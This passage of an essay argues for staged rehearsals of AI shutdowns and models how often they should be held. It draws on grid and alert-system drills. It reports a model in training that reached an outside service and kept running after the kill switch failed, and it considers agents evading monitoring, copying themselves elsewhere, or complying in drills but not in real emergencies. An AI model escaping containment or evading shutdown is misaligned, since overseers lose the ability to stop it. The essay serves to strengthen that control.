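Neighbouring grid operators also prepared. *Lithuanian transmission system operator plans to conduct an isolated operation test*, published by Latvia's operator, AST, lists the lines that Litgrid would disconnect. Estonia's operator, Elering, took precautions and saw no malfunctions, according to its report *The Lithuanian isolated operation test did not cause any malfunctions* (2023).

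The test mainly confirmed what Litgrid's engineers expected, but Lithuania's energy minister said it would help him persuade Latvia and Estonia to leave the Russian-controlled network sooner (The Baltic Times, *Energy minister hails Lithuania’s test as argument for Baltic states*, 2023). On 8 February 2025 the three countries disconnected together and ran a joint test before joining the continental European grid the next day (Lithuania's Ministry of Energy, *Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia successfully disconnected from the Russian electricity grid*, 2025).

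But the 2023 test was easier than a real emergency. Litgrid chose the day, had prepared for months, and could still draw power from Poland and Sweden. The test's success is therefore weaker evidence of how the grid would handle a sudden disconnection on a winter evening.

### What only a real stop could show

OpenAI learned during a real incident that one of its shutdown mechanisms did not work. On 20 September 2026, a model in training contacted an outside service it should not have been able to reach. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that the kill switch had failed.

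People were also slow to intervene. A human reviewer began looking at the alert three minutes after it arrived, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, and OpenAI later revised its intervention procedures.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the September run, set out the company's 30-minute rule for serious alerts. The run continued for five times that long. The rule may not have applied, since the monitoring system had rated some incidents of this kind as less severe than OpenAI expected. Either way, a rehearsal that began with a realistic alert could have shown how long staff took to act on it.

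It is less certain that a rehearsal would have found the fault in the automatic shutdown. If a connection was broken, any rehearsal would have revealed it. If the fault appeared only in certain types of training run, the company would have had to rehearse with one of those.

In November OpenAI introduced a new stopping system for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has its own number, and the software running the model keeps checking whether that number still has permission. If Control Room breaks down, all the jobs lose permission.

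This last feature exposes some hidden faults, because staff will notice at once if a breakdown stops their work. It also means one breakdown could halt a lot of research.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or another program decides to stop the job. The delay in September lasted two and a half hours, more than 250 times as long. Testing the switch alone reveals nothing about that delay, so a useful rehearsal has to include the people who read the alerts and give the order.

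A rehearsal could also show whether an agent's work stops when the model does. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's other software may keep running after Control Room has cut off the model. If an agent had written a program to send 1,000 emails and had just started it, stopping the model would prevent the agent from writing another program, but the emails would still go out.

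Finding every copy of a model is a similar problem. OpenAI overlooked one version of its research model in July. During a rehearsal, engineers could look for activity on machines that should be idle. This would be a better check than the company's own list of copies, which may be wrong.

Cutting the electricity might not stop a data centre, because data centres have generators for power cuts. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told those on the East Coast to use their generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the electricity as the last of six steps, to use only if monitoring, network disconnection and several kinds of shutdown have failed. A trial at one building could show whether operators can switch off the backup supply as well as the mains.

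Some weaknesses can be found without a live test. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) reports that US electricity law offers almost no way to disconnect a data centre quickly, and that a court order could come too late to stop an AI agent from copying itself elsewhere. Colgan and his colleagues found this by studying the law. Companies and officials should look for problems on paper first and use live rehearsals only for those they can't find that way.

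To find out whether customers coped, the organisers would have to ask them to record what stopped working and what they did instead. The provider's own records would show that a clinic sent no requests for five minutes, but not whether its staff managed to book appointments by hand.

Some evidence suggests that restarting is possible, at least for research. OpenAI resumed training its most powerful models on 1 October after the September pause, with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. But a training run has no customers waiting for it to restart. OpenAI's public services also have a separate system for taking models down, so neither the restart nor the 35-second limit is evidence about ChatGPT.

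### What five minutes would miss

A five-minute stop is long enough to show whether a switch works but too short to show whether people can manage without the service, because office staff could wait for it to return. In a three-day outage, unfinished work would pile up and the few people who still knew how to do the work by hand would get tired.

A test can be too short for the equipment. In 2011, one company's machines could not rebroadcast any alert shorter than 75 seconds, so its customers never received the 30-second test. Another company said the test was too short for its engineers to take over by hand when the automatic equipment failed. Likewise, a five-minute power cut at a data centre could show that the generators start, but not how long their fuel would last.

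A provider's rehearsal would also miss copies the provider does not control. Colgan and his colleagues imagine a company that licenses a model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The original developer cannot shut down that copy, so even a perfect rehearsal by the developer would not affect it. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so copies could run at many smaller sites.

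The people in charge will cooperate in a rehearsal, but they may not in an emergency. A company might refuse to stop a profitable service, or its managers might spend hours arguing about whether the danger is real. A drill that everyone has agreed to cannot show how quickly a court or government could overrule the company.

The model might also stop when told to in a drill but not in an emergency, since Colgan and his colleagues see signs from tests that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring. The best protection is a switch that works whether or not the model complies. Control Room is closer to this than a request to the agent would be, because it works in the software that runs the model.

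### A staged rehearsal

After the accident on Harmony of the Seas, the ship's owner had crews lower the lifeboat empty before anyone got in. An AI company could similarly start by shutting down an agent whose work does not matter, then stop larger parts of its service as it learns what goes wrong.

| Stage | What stops | What the company could learn |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | An agent working on invented data, then one doing real work that staff can easily undo | Whether programs and queued tasks stop along with the agent |
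| One service | One product, first for customers who volunteer and then for all its users | Which customers depend on it without knowing, and whether it restarts properly |
| One region | All the company's services in one region | Whether other regions can take the extra traffic, and how long the backlog lasts |
| Several providers | Services at two or more companies for the same few minutes | Whether customers' alternatives fail at the same time |

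The small rehearsals would provide most of the statistical evidence because staff can repeat them often. If a company stops 300 single agents without a failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below about 1 per cent. If an industry held two large drills a year for ten years without a failure, it could be equally confident only that the chance was below about 14 per cent.

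But the large stages would still be necessary, because parts that pass their tests separately can still fail when used together, as happened with the US alert network. The company should move to the next stage only after it has stopped and restarted the current one several times without serious trouble.

The last stage need not affect the general public. A few dozen organisations could volunteer to lose access to every AI provider for an afternoon while everyone else kept theirs. This would test their alternatives for much longer than five minutes, and any harm would fall on people who had agreed to the risk. It would not test whether the providers can all restart at the same time, so they might still need to stop briefly together.

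Customers need enough notice to pause agents that are in the middle of important tasks. The organisers of the 2011 alert test gave five months' notice and avoided a scare, whereas the deception at Strathmore University led people to jump from windows. The organisers of a shutdown rehearsal could still announce it without telling operators which fault they will have to handle, since experiments with pilots suggest that people learn more from practising unpredictable problems.

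To avoid repeating the confusion in Hawaii, every message in a shutdown rehearsal should be labelled as a drill, and none should contain phrases reserved for a real emergency. Staff should also have a way to report a real emergency that begins during the drill. The service should resume only after an authorised person confirms that no real shutdown order is in force.

Two people should have to approve the shutdown, as Hawaii now requires for alerts. They should also check beforehand that the restart codes work and that the people on duty can find them. In 1971, the warning centre's staff could not find the codes they needed.

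Some users should be exempt, at least at first. The FCC let Alaska miss the 2011 test because of a storm, and an AI company could leave hospitals and the defenders of critical infrastructure connected. But their dependence on AI matters most. They could instead practise working without AI for an hour while it stays ready to take over, which would reveal many of the same problems with much less danger.

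The organisers should write abort criteria before the rehearsal begins. They might end it if a hospital reports a failure, if emergency calls rise sharply, or if the shutdown spreads beyond the chosen region. Criteria set in advance might have ended OpenAI's hacking test after the alert in June.

Ending a shutdown rehearsal early means restarting the service, and the restart may fail. Relying on it for safety would be a mistake like that of the pilots at Perpignan, who relied on the stall protection they were testing to keep them safe. An AI company should therefore keep a second copy of the service running and ready to take customers back, at least until it has restarted the first one successfully several times.

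After the restart, someone who did not carry out the shutdown should check that everything is back on. In an AI service, a safety filter might stay off while the model appears to work normally, like the valves left closed at Three Mile Island. The checker should confirm that filters and monitoring are working before agents can resume their tasks, then look for jobs the agents lost or did twice.

Independent observers would make the results more credible. They should be able to examine how staff made decisions, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow when METR investigated the July break-in. They should also publish a result for every rehearsal, including uneventful ones, because gaps like those in the 2011 alert results could make a system look better than it is.

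### How often should companies rehearse?

The formula for the best interval between tests, T = √(2pK/(dfC)), can also be applied to a shutdown rehearsal. All the values below are invented, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose that, on average, a company's shutdown system develops a hidden fault once every two years (f = 0.5) and the company needs an emergency shutdown of its service once a century (d = 0.01). A failed shutdown costs $10 billion (C). The expected loss from each rehearsal, including ordinary disruption to customers, is $1 million (pK). The formula gives √0.04 = 0.2 years, so the company should rehearse about every two and a half months.

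The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they are. The calculations do not use the formula's approximation.

| Unknown | Low value | Best interval | High value | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden faults per year (f) | 0.25 | 3.5 months | 1 | 8 weeks |
| Emergencies per year (d) | 0.001 | 8.5 months | 0.1 | 3 weeks |
| Expected loss per rehearsal (pK) | $100,000 | 3 weeks | $10 million | 8.5 months |
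| Cost of a failed shutdown (C) | $100 million | 3.4 years | $1 trillion | 1 week |

The harm from a failed shutdown, C, affects the result most. The formula gives C no special weight, but its range is much wider than the others. A wide range is reasonable because a model that fails to shut down might only run up a large bill, or it might disable hospitals and power stations across a continent.

Rehearsing shutdowns on single agents and small services would show how often faults appear and how much disruption each stop causes. But even a thousand successful rehearsals would not show how much damage a dangerous model could do if the switch failed. Companies could already publish some of the figures on faults and disruption. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it uses Control Room to stop jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms.

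In this model, rehearsing is worthwhile only if the expected loss from each rehearsal is less than dC/f, where C is the cost of a failed shutdown. With the original values, that limit is $200 million, so almost any careful rehearsal at one company would fall below it. If a failed shutdown costs only $100 million, the limit drops to $2 million, and a rehearsal with an expected loss of $10 million would do more harm than good however often it was run.

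The same reasoning applies to ControlAI's proposal to stop every provider at once, but only faults that smaller rehearsals cannot find should count toward the benefit of such a drill. Suppose these faults arise once every 20 years (f = 0.05) and each drill has an expected loss of $100 million. If a failed shutdown costs $100 million, the industry should never hold the drill. If it costs $10 billion, the best interval between drills is about seven years, and if it costs $1 trillion, about eight months. Only the last interval is close to the six months ControlAI proposes.
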